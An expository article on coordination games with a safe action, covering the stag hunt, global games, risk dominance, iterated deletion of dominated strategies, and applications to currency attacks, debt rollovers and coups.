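# Safe Actions as Outside Options in Coordination Games under Incomplete Information

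## Coordination games with a safe action

In a coordination game, a player's payoff from an action is higher when more of the other players take it too. Examples include firms deciding whether to adopt a technology that needs a minimum number of users, and speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. Many of these games also have a fallback, such as keeping the old equipment or staying out of the market. An *outside option* is the payoff that a player can secure without coordinating. In the simplest case it comes from a *safe action*, which gives the same payoff whatever the other players do and whatever the circumstances turn out to be. The coordinating action is then the *risky action*.

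The size of the outside option matters even to players who would rather not use it, because each has to guess whether the others will take the risk, and the others have the same option and face the same guess. Game theorists call this *strategic uncertainty*, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. If everyone knows the stakes exactly, such a game often has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody takes the risk and one in which nobody does. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied *global games*, in which each player has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the stakes. These games very often have only one stable outcome.

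### The stag hunt

The usual example goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only if each keeps to his post. If a hare ran past one of them, he thought, that hunter would chase it without scruple. As Skyrms (2004) points out in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Rousseau doesn't specify what a hare is worth or how likely the hunt is to succeed, so theorists choose the payoffs themselves. Suppose two hunters choose simultaneously, without talking. If both hunt stag, each gets 10. If only one does, he gets 0. A hunter who chases a hare gets 6 whatever the other does.

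| Payoff to you | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 6 | 6 |

Hare is the safe action here, and the outside option is 6.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare lowers their payoff from 10 to 6. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag lowers their payoff from 6 to 0. Both combinations are therefore equilibria, and both are *strict*, meaning that a player who switches alone always does worse.

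Stag hunting is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Hare hunting is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an action is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. A player with that belief expects 5 from hunting stag and 6 from hunting hare.

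More generally, a hunter who puts probability p on the other hunting stag expects 10p from hunting stag, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 0.6. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, measure the size of stag's "basin of attraction", the largest probability of the other hunting hare at which stag is still a best choice. Here it is 0.4, so stag is not risk dominant, which would require a basin larger than one half.

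If the value of a hare falls from 6 to 4 and the value of a stag stays the same, a hunter needs p to exceed only 0.4 to hunt stag, so stag becomes risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. Stag is risk dominant only when a hare is worth less than 5, but it is payoff dominant whenever a hare is worth less than 10.

Neither property settles what the hunters will do. Rationality alone rules out neither outcome, because stag is the best choice for a hunter who expects stag and hare is the best choice for one who expects hare. Game theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium, which are extra tests that discard, for example, equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. These refinements do not help here, because both outcomes are strict equilibria. Every strict equilibrium passes all the established tests, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) observe in *Equilibrium selection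 in stag hunt games*.

One argument for stag is that the hunters know they would persuade each other to choose it if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson counter with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You break even on average if the stranger accepts with probability 0.9. Both players accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

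John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both kinds of dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, gave payoff dominance priority where the two conflict. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, reports an objection to their reasoning by Robert Aumann. Aumann considers a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 0 for hunting stag alone, while a player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. Even a hare hunter therefore does better if the other hunts stag. Both players have a reason to promise to hunt stag whatever they intend to do, so the promise carries no information.

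The objection is somewhat weaker when the safe action is truly safe, since a hare hunter who gets 6 regardless of what the other player does has no reason to mislead anyone. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) considers a two-player investment game in which the players may first announce what they have privately observed, and adds a small amount, possibly negative, to each player's payoff whenever the other invests. Honest announcements that lead to the best outcome can be an equilibrium if that amount is zero or negative, but not if it is positive. A strictly safe action corresponds to an amount of zero, so even a slight gain from the other player's investing rules out this equilibrium.

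Harsanyi (1995) returned to the problem in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. He used the strength of each player's incentive to play each strategy to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and selected the most probable one. Neither criterion reliably predicts behavior in laboratory experiments. Dal Bó and colleagues found that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to hunt stag.

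### A model with a state and a safe payoff

The hunters know what a hare and a stag are worth. Investors are rarely so lucky, and the standard model adds an unknown quantity for this reason. A large number of players each choose between a risky and a safe action. The risky action pays

θ + l − 1,

where θ, the *state*, stands for how good the underlying opportunity is, and l is the share of the other players who take the risky action, between 0 and 1. The safe action pays s. Morris and Shin analyse this game with s set to zero.

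Suppose first that θ is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. There are three cases.

- If θ is below s, the safe action is best whatever the others do. Even if everyone else takes the risk, the risky action pays only θ.
- If θ is above 1 + s, the risky action is best whatever the others do. Even a player who takes it alone gets θ − 1, which is more than s.
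- If θ lies between s and 1 + s, there are two equilibria in which everyone acts alike. Taking the risk is best if all the others do, and playing safe is best if none of them does.

The stag hunt is a special case of this model. With its payoffs divided by 10, stag yields 1 if both players hunt it and 0 if only one does, which is θ + l − 1 with θ = 1. Hare yields s = 0.6. The middle range of θ then runs from 0.6 to 1.6, which includes θ = 1.

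The middle range also has a third, unstable equilibrium, in which a share 1 + s − θ of the players take the risk and everyone is indifferent between the two actions. In the stag hunt, that share is 0.6, the break-even probability from before. If slightly more players take the risk, everyone prefers to take it.

Which action is better depends only on the difference between θ and s, so raising the safe payoff by 0.1 changes the players' choices exactly as lowering the state by 0.1 would. Both ends of the middle range rise with s, and its width stays 1. Morris and Shin can therefore set s to zero without loss of generality when studying a single game, but s has to stay in the formula when comparing games with different safe payoffs.

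### Private signals

Common knowledge of θ is a strong assumption, and relaxing it slightly changes the analysis a great deal. Suppose each player sees only a *private signal* x, equal to θ plus an error. In Morris and Shin's version, the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and every value of θ is equally likely beforehand. A player with signal x then believes that θ is distributed around x with standard deviation σ, and that each other player's signal is distributed around x with standard deviation √2σ.

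A strategy assigns an action to every signal a player might receive. A player using a *cutoff strategy* takes the risk if their signal is above a number k, the *cutoff*, and otherwise plays safe. A *best reply* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the player expects the others to do. In a *threshold equilibrium*, every player uses a cutoff strategy with a finite cutoff, and each strategy is a best reply to the others. In an *all-safe equilibrium*, everyone takes the safe action whatever their signal.

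The ranges of θ below s and above 1 + s are the *dominance regions*. They matter even to players who are nearly certain that θ lies elsewhere, because of *iterated deletion*. This procedure removes every plan that a rational player would reject whatever the others did, then every plan that a rational player would reject once those are gone, and so on.

If s = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, a player with a signal below 0.6 plays safe, because the expected payoff from the risky action is below 0.6 even if everyone else takes the risk. A player with a signal of 0.62 would slightly prefer the risky action if everyone else took it. But this player expects about 39 percent of the others to have signals below 0.6 and play safe, which reduces the expected payoff from the risky action to at most about 0.23. This player therefore plays safe too, and the same argument can be repeated from a higher signal. Players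 with signals above 1.6 take the risk, and similar reasoning works downwards from there. In this model the two arguments meet at a single cutoff, s + ½.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme discovered this effect. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), they proved that in games with two players and two actions, iterated deletion forces everyone to play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. Harsanyi and Selten had proposed risk dominance as a sensible criterion, whereas Carlsson and van Damme derived it from what the players know. Morris and Shin applied the idea to speculative currency attacks in 1998, and a large applied literature followed (Yildiz, *Global Games*, MIT lecture slides).

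In their stag hunt paper, van Damme and Carlsson explain the reasoning using Rousseau's example, where hunters are uncertain how many hares are in the forest and therefore what the safe payoff is. Suppose the hunt needs everybody. A hunter who estimates that hares are worth slightly less than a share of the stag has to worry that another hunter's estimate is slightly higher and that this hunter will leave to catch hares, so the first hunter leaves too. A third hunter with a still lower estimate worries that the first will leave, and this process can continue until the hunt fails even in forests with few hares.

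The result depends on everyone estimating the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each independently meet a hare with a small probability ε and would certainly chase it. Suppose a hunter who has met no hare gets 0.6 from giving up and 1 from a successful hunt. Staying at the post is an equilibrium for these hunters if the chance that none of the others has met a hare is at least 0.6. When ε is 1 percent, that chance is about 91 percent with ten hunters, so they can keep hunting together. With a hundred hunters it is about 37 percent, and they give up. The chain of worries does not arise here because a hunter learns nothing about the others' luck from his own.

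### What it means for the safe action to "dominate"

Writers on these games use "dominate" for several different claims about the safe action, which are easy to confuse.

The safe action is strictly dominant when it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so no belief about them can justify taking the risky action. In the basic model, this happens when θ is below s.

Risk dominance compares the two actions under the belief that the other player is equally likely to choose either. In the two-player version of the model, the risky action then has an expected payoff of θ − ½, so the safe action is risk dominant whenever θ is below s + ½. In part of that range, a player with good reason to expect the other to choose the risky action should still choose it too.

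Iterated deletion may also leave the safe action as the only one that rational players with private signals will choose. This can happen at signals where the safe action is not strictly dominant, such as the 0.62 above. With two players and very small errors, iterated deletion selects the same action as risk dominance, but with three or more players they can select different actions.

Suppose three hunters must all hunt stag to win 1 each, and a hare is worth 0.35. Harsanyi and Selten's extended definition of risk dominance has each hunter initially expect each of the others to hunt stag with probability 0.65, independently. Both do so with probability 0.42, which exceeds 0.35, so stag hunting is risk dominant. Now suppose the hunters have slightly noisy estimates of a hare's value. A hunter whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff between hunting stag and hunting hare thinks it equally likely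 that none, one or both of the others have lower estimates. The hunt succeeds only if both do, which has probability one third. Hunters therefore hunt stag only when a hare is worth less than a third, and at 0.35 iterated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only hare hunting.

The remaining claim is that players would get more, on average, from a sure payoff than from the threshold equilibrium. This can never be true of the safe action in the basic model, because each player could always choose s and so takes the risk in equilibrium only if their signal makes it worth at least s in expectation. When θ is just below the cutoff, fewer than half of the players take the risk, and those who do get less than s. Averaged over all the states that a signal leaves possible, though, the gains at least cover these losses. A sure payoff can beat the threshold equilibrium only if it is larger than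 s and a player must take it or refuse it before the game begins.

Within the game, players take the risk too rarely. They would all be better off taking it together whenever θ is above s, but they coordinate on it only when θ is above s + ½. In the stag hunt with a hare worth 6, the state is 1, which lies between these thresholds of 0.6 and 1.1. Two hunters with very accurate private signals of that state would each get 6 when they could have had 10.

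## How the safe payoff sets the cutoff

The cutoff s + ½ depends on the beliefs of a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. Players with higher signals prefer the risky action and players with lower signals prefer the safe one, so this player must be indifferent. The safe action gives this player s, and the risky action's payoff depends on how many of the others take it.

### The belief of a player at the cutoff

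The other players take the risk when their signals are above the cutoff, so a player at the cutoff has to estimate what share of them saw a higher signal. Morris and Shin calculate the probability of each share using the basic model's flat prior, which treats every state as equally likely before players see their signals.

1. Suppose the state is θ. The share of players with signals above x is then 1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
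2. This share is smaller than a given number q when θ is below x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − q).
3. To a player with signal x, θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ, so the probability that θ is below x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − q) is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − q)), which equals q.

So the player thinks the share of others who saw a higher signal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. For example, the player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the share is below 10 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is below half. This is the *uniform belief*, which Morris and Shin call Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that unknown possibilities should count as equally likely.

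Suppose σ = 0.05 and a player's signal is 0.7. Fewer than 10 percent of the other players have higher signals if the state is below about 0.636, and more than 90 percent do if it is above about 0.764. The player gives each of these cases a probability of 10 percent. If the errors are ten times smaller, the two states are about 0.694 and 0.706, but the probabilities are still 10 percent. Players with more accurate signals can therefore estimate the state more precisely, but they are just as uncertain about how their own signals compare with the others'.

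The rank of a player's signal depends only on how the player's error compares with the others' errors. Someone with an unusually large positive error ranks near the top whatever the state is. With a flat prior, a player who sees a signal of 0.7 learns nothing about whether the error was positive or negative, and so nothing about rank. In a group of ten, the number of others with higher signals is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.

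Morris and Shin prove the result for any continuous distribution of errors, so the errors needn't be normal or even symmetric. The prior needn't be flat either if the signals are accurate enough, because a smooth prior is nearly flat over the narrow range of states that are likely given an accurate signal.

Some versions of the argument assume less than the full uniform belief. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) restates one such version, by Morris, Shin and Yildiz, for games with very many players. In this version, a player's rank is the share of other players whom that player expects to be less optimistic about the state, and the argument relies on players who believe their rank is close to the median.

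Only a player at the cutoff holds the uniform belief. If the cutoff is 0.7 and σ is 0.05, a player with a signal of 0.8 expects about 92 percent of the others to take the risk. Morris and Shin point out that a player who knows nothing about equilibrium can still find the right action by estimating θ from the signal, assuming that the share of others who take the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and choosing the action with the higher expected payoff. This assumption is wrong for a player with a signal of 0.8, but it doesn't change the choice, because the true belief favors the risky action even more strongly.

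### From the belief to the cutoff

A player at the cutoff expects θ to equal the signal x and l, the share of the others who take the risk, to average ½. The risky action, which pays θ + l − 1, therefore has an expected payoff of x − ½. Setting this equal to the safe payoff gives

x = s + ½.

If s = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.7. A player with a signal of 0.7 expects 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 from the risky action, the same as from the safe one.

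A small increase in a player's signal raises the expected payoff from the risky action by much more. With σ = 0.05, raising the signal from 0.70 to 0.72 raises the expected payoff from about 0.20 to about 0.33, mostly because the player now expects more of the others to take the risk. At a signal of 0.72, the player expects about 61 percent of them to do so.

Each unit of safe payoff raises the cutoff by one unit, which can change behavior sharply when signals are accurate. Suppose the state is 0.75 and σ is 0.05. If s = 0.2, about 84 percent of players have signals above the cutoff of 0.7, so they take the risk and get about 0.59 each. If s rises to 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.8 and only about 16 percent take the risk. The average payoff across all players falls from about 0.53 to about 0.24. Each player has a better fallback, but in this state that gain is smaller than the loss from fewer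 players taking the risk.

When the safe payoff s is 0.2, taking the risk together becomes worthwhile at a state of 0.2, but the cutoff is 0.7. In a state of 0.65, for example, each player would get 0.65 if everyone took the risk. With σ = 0.05, only about 16 percent of the players take it, and they get −0.19 while the rest get 0.2.

The gap between the cutoff and the efficient threshold is the same whatever the safe payoff is. It arises because efficiency requires everyone to join, while a player at the cutoff expects, on average, half of the others to join. If the risky action paid θ + b(l − 1), so that each missing participant reduced the payoff by b times as much, the cutoff would be s + b/2 and the gap b/2. Players would therefore waste fewer opportunities when they depended on each other less. Morris and Shin note that repeated play and institutions often let people do better than in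 this one-shot benchmark.

### A fixed prize for enough participants

In the model so far, each extra participant adds a little to the payoff. Other projects, such as a communications network that needs a minimum number of subscribers, yield nothing until enough people join. Suppose the risky action yields a prize V if at least a share k of the others take it, and nothing otherwise. From here on, k stands for this required share, not the cutoff. The safe action yields s.

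Under the uniform belief, the probability that at least a share k of the others join is 1 − k. The expected payoff from joining is therefore (1 − k)V, and a player joins when

1 − k ≥ s/V.

If the prize is 15 and two thirds of the others must join, the boundary for the safe payoff is s = 5. A player with a safe payoff of 6 therefore turns down a project that would pay everyone 15 if they all joined. Joining would be worthwhile for this player only if the project required at most 60 percent of the others to join.

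Only the ratio of the prize to the safe payoff matters, so doubling both does not change the cutoff for players who care only about their average payoff in money.

This version has no explicit θ. The private information can concern the size of the prize, the sure payoff (like the number of hares in van Damme and Carlsson's forest), or the players themselves. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) present two such global games, one with private information about the monetary payoffs and one about how much each player dislikes risk.

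The boundary is somewhat higher in small groups, as Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) calculate for a prize of €15 in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*. If K of N players must join for success, a player who joins needs at least K − 1 others to join too. The number of others who join is equally likely to be any of the N values from 0 to N − 1, and N − K + 1 of these are high enough. The chance of success is therefore 1 − (K − 1)/N, and the boundary is that chance times the prize.

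| Group size | A third of the others must join | Two thirds of the others must join | All the others must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €11.25 | €7.50 | €3.75 |
| 7 | €10.71 | €6.43 | €2.14 |
| 10 | €10.50 | €6.00 | €1.50 |
| Very large | €10.00 | €5.00 | €0.00 |

*Highest sure payoff at which a player who is indifferent to risk should join for a €15 prize*

When everyone must join, the cutoff for the safe payoff is the prize divided by the size of the group. In the two-player stag hunt, the cutoff is 5, so stag is risk dominant when a hare is worth less than 5. For any fixed prize, the cutoff approaches zero as the group grows, so a large enough group will choose any given positive safe payoff over a project that needs everyone.

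### Players who dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that a half chance of 10 is as good as 5 for certain. Most people would rather have the 5. Economists represent this preference by a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount of money grows, such as the square root of the amount. With square-root utility and a very large group, the boundary of the fixed-prize game satisfies

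(1 − k)√V = √s, so s = (1 − k)²V.

For V = 15 and k = 2/3, risk aversion lowers the boundary from 5 to about 1.67. The players would all still prefer 15 each to any smaller sure payoff, but a wider range of sure payoffs prevents them from reaching that outcome.

Square-root utility is only an example, and Heinemann and colleagues also calculate the boundary for a player who is indifferent between €7.50 for certain and a two-thirds chance of €15. If this player's relative risk aversion (risk aversion measured in proportion to the amounts at stake) is constant, it must be 0.415. In a group of ten where seven must join, such a player should join only if the sure payoff is at most about €3.13, compared with €6 for a risk-neutral player.

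Risk aversion can also change which action is risk dominant. In the stag hunt with a stag worth 10, stag is risk dominant for hunters with square-root utility only if a hare is worth less than 2.5. A hare worth 4 therefore makes hare risk dominant for them, although stag was risk dominant at that value for risk-neutral hunters. With fourth-root utility, the hare would have to be worth less than 0.625 for stag to be risk dominant.

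In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) show that risk aversion can change which action is risk dominant even when neither action has a constant payoff. In their example, two players choose between a and b. Action a pays 16 if the other player also chooses a, and 0 otherwise. Action b pays 7 if the other player chooses a, and 8 if the other player chooses b. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either, a pays 8 on average and b pays 7.5, so a is risk dominant for risk-neutral players. With square-root utility, the expected utility of a is 2 and that of b is about 2.74, so b becomes risk dominant.

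They also find a condition that rules out such reversals. They call one action *safer* than another if an increase in a player's risk aversion never shrinks the set of beliefs at which the player prefers it. To check this from the payoffs, pair each case in which the first action is better with each case in which the second is better. The first action is safer if, in every pair, both of its payoffs lie between the second action's two payoffs. Action b passes because 7 and 8 lie between 0 and 16. An action with a constant payoff always passes when neither action dominates the other.

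If the risk-dominant action is also the safer one, no increase in risk aversion can make the other action risk dominant. In coordination games of this kind, the risk-dominant action is safer when players would get at least as much by coordinating on the other action. In a stag hunt where hare is risk dominant, it therefore stays risk dominant however risk averse the hunters become. But enough risk aversion can change the risk-dominant action from stag to hare, as long as a hare is worth something and a failed stag hunt is worth nothing.

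The safe action can also be the active one. Pease and Whitmeyer also consider a group in which everyone benefits if at least one person reports wrongdoing, but reporting lowers the reporter's own payoff. Someone who reports gets the same payoff whatever the others do, while someone who stays silent benefits only if another person reports. Suppose an investigation is worth 10 to everyone, no investigation is worth 0, and reporting reduces the reporter's payoff by 3. A risk-neutral person stays silent if the chance that someone else will report is above 70 percent. With square-root utility, the threshold rises to about 84 percent. This isn't a coordination game, because players have less reason to report when others do, but risk aversion still favors the action with the constant payoff.

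### Currency attacks and debt rollovers

Economists have used the same reasoning to model financial crises. A higher safe payoff can make a crisis less or more likely, depending on whether the coordinating action causes the crisis or prevents it.

The first example is a central bank that keeps its currency at a fixed exchange rate, or peg. Speculators can attack the peg by selling the currency. In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), an attack costs each speculator r and pays 1 if the peg falls, while staying out pays nothing. The state θ is the strength of the peg, and the peg falls if the share of speculators who attack exceeds θ. Speculators attack when their signals of θ are low.

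If θ were common knowledge and lay between 0 and 1, the peg could either survive or fall. With private signals there is a critical strength θ*, at which the share of speculators who attack is exactly θ*. If the peg is weaker than this, more of them attack and it falls. If it is stronger, fewer attack and it survives. The peg therefore falls when the share attacking is above θ*. A speculator at the cutoff thinks that every share is equally likely, and so gives this a probability of 1 − θ*. Indifference between attacking and staying out requires 1 − θ* = r, so the peg falls when θ is below

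θ* = 1 − r.

If attacking costs 0.1, pegs weaker than 0.9 fall, but if it costs 0.4, only those weaker than 0.6 do. Interest rates are one source of this cost, since a speculator has to borrow the currency to sell it. Paying speculators c to stay out would have the same effect as raising the cost by c, because it lowers the gain from a successful attack and raises the loss from a failed one by c. The formula applies when speculators learn nothing about θ from r.

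In the version by Morris and Shin, the profit from an attack depends on the state, because a stronger economy's currency loses less value when the peg falls. An attack succeeds if at least a share a(θ) of the speculators join it, and a speculator at the cutoff believes this will happen with probability 1 − a(θ). At the critical state, this probability times the profit equals the cost of attacking. If a devaluation yields a profit of 0.2 and attacking costs 0.02, speculators attack unless success requires more than 90 percent of them. Morris and Shin's 1998 paper misstated this condition, and Heinemann corrected it.

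These models imply that cheap attacks nearly always succeed when success is possible at all. *Risk and wealth in a model of self-fulfilling currency attacks* (Guimaraes and Morris, 2007) shows how much this depends on attitudes to risk. In its model, investors choose how much of the currency to sell, not just whether to attack, and risk-averse investors still bet against the peg but sell less. Suppose the state lies in the range where either outcome would be possible under common knowledge. When attacking is cheap compared with the possible profit, the probability of devaluation is then close to 1 if investors are risk-neutral. It is below 0.5 if their relative risk aversion is above 1, and it approaches 0 as risk aversion grows without limit.

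Guimaraes and Morris also warn against deciding in advance which action is safe. A speculator who has to borrow pesos to sell them takes a risk by attacking, but for an investor who already owns pesos, selling is the safe choice. Models with only two actions have to treat one of them as safe. Some explanations of how crises spread assume that selling is safe, so that investors who lose money in one country become more cautious and withdraw from another. In Guimaraes and Morris's model, investors who lose money bet less against a second currency, which makes a crisis there less likely. If investors can't sell borrowed currency, their losses make that crisis more likely.

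The peg model also applies to political regimes. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) estimate a version of it using data on coups. People who join a successful coup gain b, those who join a failed one lose c, and those who stay at home get nothing. With very accurate signals, the uniform belief implies that the regime falls when its strength is below b/(b + c). If b = 3 and c = 1, the critical strength is 0.75. If staying at home is worth 1 instead of 0, people who join a successful coup gain only 2 relative to staying at home, and those who join a failed one lose 2, so the critical strength drops to 0.5. Their model separates the benefits of a coup from the strength of the regime. They want to explain why coup attempts have become rarer while the share that succeed has changed little. This pattern could reflect stronger regimes, weaker incentives to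 rebel or changes in what people know.

In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, Ui (2024) models a firm whose creditors must decide whether to renew their loans. A creditor who leaves collects collateral worth s. A creditor who stays gets 1 if the firm survives and nothing if it fails. The firm survives if the share of creditors who leave is below θ, the firm's strength.

When creditors choose whether to stay with a firm or leave, the coordinating action is to stay. A firm of strength θ survives if the share of creditors who leave is less than θ. At the critical strength θ*, a creditor at the cutoff thinks every share is equally likely, so she expects the firm to survive with probability θ*. Staying is worth θ* to her and leaving is worth s. She is indifferent between the two, so θ* = s, and the firm fails when θ is below s. A better outside option therefore makes currency crises less likely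 and debt crises more likely.

| | Currency attack | Debt rollover |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | Stay out | Leave and take the collateral |
| Risky action | Attack the peg | Renew the loan |
| Crisis when θ is below | 1 − r | s |
| Critical θ when r or s is 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Critical θ when r or s is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both models, people take the coordinating action less often than would benefit them. Firms with strength between 0 and s fail although they would survive if every creditor stayed. Pegs with strength between 1 − r and 1 survive although speculators would profit from attacking together.

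Collateral can make a loan worth less. In Morris and Shin's version of the debt model, the firm fails if θ is below z times the share of creditors who leave, where z measures the damage departures do. In equilibrium, the firm fails when θ is below zs, where s is the collateral. Before anyone receives a signal, the loan is worth 1 − (1 − s)P, where P is the probability that the firm fails. Morris and Shin consider z = 10 and a state drawn from the standard normal distribution. Without collateral, the firm fails only if θ is below zero, so the loan is worth 0.5. With collateral of 0.2, the firm fails if θ is below 2, which happens about 98 percent of the time, and the loan is worth only about 0.22. Collateral has to exceed 0.5 to make the loan worth more than it would be with none. For small amounts of collateral, the increase in the risk of failure outweighs the extra protection if the firm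 fails.

### Why only the difference in payoffs counts

A single formula covers the peg, the coup and the firm. Ui derives it from the difference between the payoffs of the two actions. Suppose people who count on the peg, the regime or the firm surviving lose A, compared with the other action, if it falls. Suppose people who bet on its falling lose B if it survives. The critical strength is

θ* = A/(A + B).

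For the peg, A is the missed profit 1 − r and B is the wasted cost r. For the regime, A is b and B is c. For the firm, A is the lost collateral s and B is the forgone gain 1 − s. The formula doesn't require either action to have a constant payoff.

Adding the same amount to the payoffs of both actions doesn't change which one a player chooses, because players who maximize expected utility choose by comparing the two expected utilities. The amount can depend on the state and on what the others do. For example, in the linear game with s = 0.2, adding 1 − l, the share of the others who play safe, to both payoffs leaves each player's choice unchanged.

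| | Risky action pays | Safe action pays |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | θ + l − 1 | 0.2 |
| After adding 1 − l to both | θ | 1.2 − l |

After the change, the payoff of the "safe" action depends on what the others do and the payoff of the "risky" action doesn't. The difference between the two payoffs is still θ + l − 1.2, so the cutoff is still 0.7. Ui therefore concludes that a safe action has no special role in standard global games. A safe action can have a special role if players don't know how accurate their signals are and judge each action by its worst case.

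The change does affect welfare. In the original game, when θ is above 0.2, the players are better off if they all take the risky action. In the altered game, they each get 1.2 if they all take the other action, so the risky action is better for the group only when θ is above 1.2. The players therefore take the risky action too often in the altered game, when θ is between 0.7 and 1.2, and too rarely in the original. We can predict behavior from payoff differences alone, but we need the payoffs themselves to judge whether that behavior is good for the players.

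Neither action's payoff has to be constant, which is useful for modeling bank runs. In a model by Goldstein and Pauzner, which Morris and Shin describe, depositors who withdraw early get a fixed amount as long as the bank can pay everyone who asks. If it can't, they share whatever is left. Withdrawing early is not strictly safe because its payoff depends on how many others withdraw. The critical state is still the one at which waiting and withdrawing have the same average payoff, taken over all possible shares of other depositors withdrawing.

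The payoffs in this argument are utilities, not amounts of money, so adding the same amount of money to both actions can change what a risk-averse player does. Heinemann and colleagues paid each participant in their experiment €5 for taking part. When winning a €15 prize requires two thirds of a very large group to join, a player with square-root utility who ignores the €5 joins if the safe payoff is at most about €1.67. If the player instead adds the €5 to every outcome, the cutoff rises to about €3.89, because they would still go home with €5 if they joined and won nothing.

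## How iterated deletion reaches the cutoff, and when the safe action survives it

The cutoff s + ½ is an equilibrium because no player gains by using a different one if everyone else uses it. Iterated deletion, working inwards from the two dominance regions, also rules out any other expectations that rational players might have of each other.

### The deletion, round by round

Consider the two-player version of the model. The risky action pays θ if the other player takes it too and θ − 1 if not, and the safe action pays s. Suppose a player with signal x expects the other to use a cutoff k. The other's signal is normally distributed around x with standard deviation √2σ, so the player thinks that the other will play safe with probability Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)). On average, the risky action then pays more than the safe one by

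x − s − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

This gain rises with x, so it equals zero at exactly one signal, which Morris and Shin call b(k). The best reply to an opponent with cutoff k is the cutoff b(k), which rises with k because a more cautious opponent gives a player reason to be more cautious too.

Suppose s = 0 and σ = 0.1. In round 1, a player with a signal below 0 chooses the safe action and a player with a signal above 1 chooses the risky one, whatever they expect the other player to do.

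In round 2, each player knows that the other will do this. At best, the opponent takes the risk at every signal above 0. Even then, a player with a signal of 0.1 thinks there is a 24 percent chance that the other's signal is below 0, and expects 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14 from the risky action. The break-even signal is b(0), about 0.148, so every player with a lower signal plays safe. At worst, the opponent takes the risk only at signals above 1. The break-even signal is then b(1), about 0.852, so every player with a higher signal takes the risk.

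Round 3 repeats the calculation with opponents who switch at 0.148 and at 0.852, and so on.

| Round | Only the safe action survives below | Only the risky action survives above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 7 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| 8 | 0.445 | 0.555 |
| 14 | 0.491 | 0.509 |

*Bounds for s = 0 and σ = 0.1. For any other safe payoff, add s to every bound.*

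The lower bound only rises and the upper bound only falls, so each converges to a signal k that is its own best reply, b(k) = k. The gain at such a signal is k − s − ½ and must equal zero, so both bounds converge to s + ½.

In the stag hunt from the beginning, the state is 1 and a hare is worth 0.6. A signal of exactly 1 is 0.4 above the safe payoff, so a hunter who receives it gives up on the stag in round 7. If σ is 0.05 instead, this takes until round 11. More accurate signals slow the deletion down because each round can rule out an action only for players who think it fairly likely that the other's signal lies beyond the current bound. The bounds approach the same cutoff for both values of σ, coming within 0.01 of it after 14 rounds when σ is 0.1 and after about 25 rounds when σ is 0.05.

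The starting points can be remote. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0, a player with a signal of 0.4 puts the chance that θ is below 0 at about 1 in 30,000. Deletion still reaches this player through others with slightly lower signals. Morris and Shin note that van Damme linked this effect to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks.

With many players, b(k) is the same function, because the share of opponents a player expects to play safe equals the probability that any given opponent does.

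### Five conditions that give a single cutoff

Very little of this depends on the linear payoff or on normal errors. Let π(l, x) be the gain from taking the risky action instead of the safe one, for a player with signal x when a share l of the others take it. In the linear game it is x + l − 1 − s. Proposition 2.1 in Morris and Shin's survey concerns a very large group of identical players with a flat prior, and it has five conditions:

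- *Complementarity:* π never falls when l rises.
- *Monotonicity in the state:* π never falls when x rises.
- *A single crossing under the uniform belief:* there is exactly one signal, θ*, at which the average of π over all shares l from 0 to 1 is zero.
- *Dominance regions at both ends:* π is negative at low enough signals and positive at high enough signals, whatever l is.
- *Continuity:* the expected value of π doesn't jump when the signal or the player's belief about l changes slightly.

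Under these conditions, the only strategy that survives iterated deletion is to play the safe action below θ* and the risky action above it, whatever the size of the errors or the shape of their distribution.

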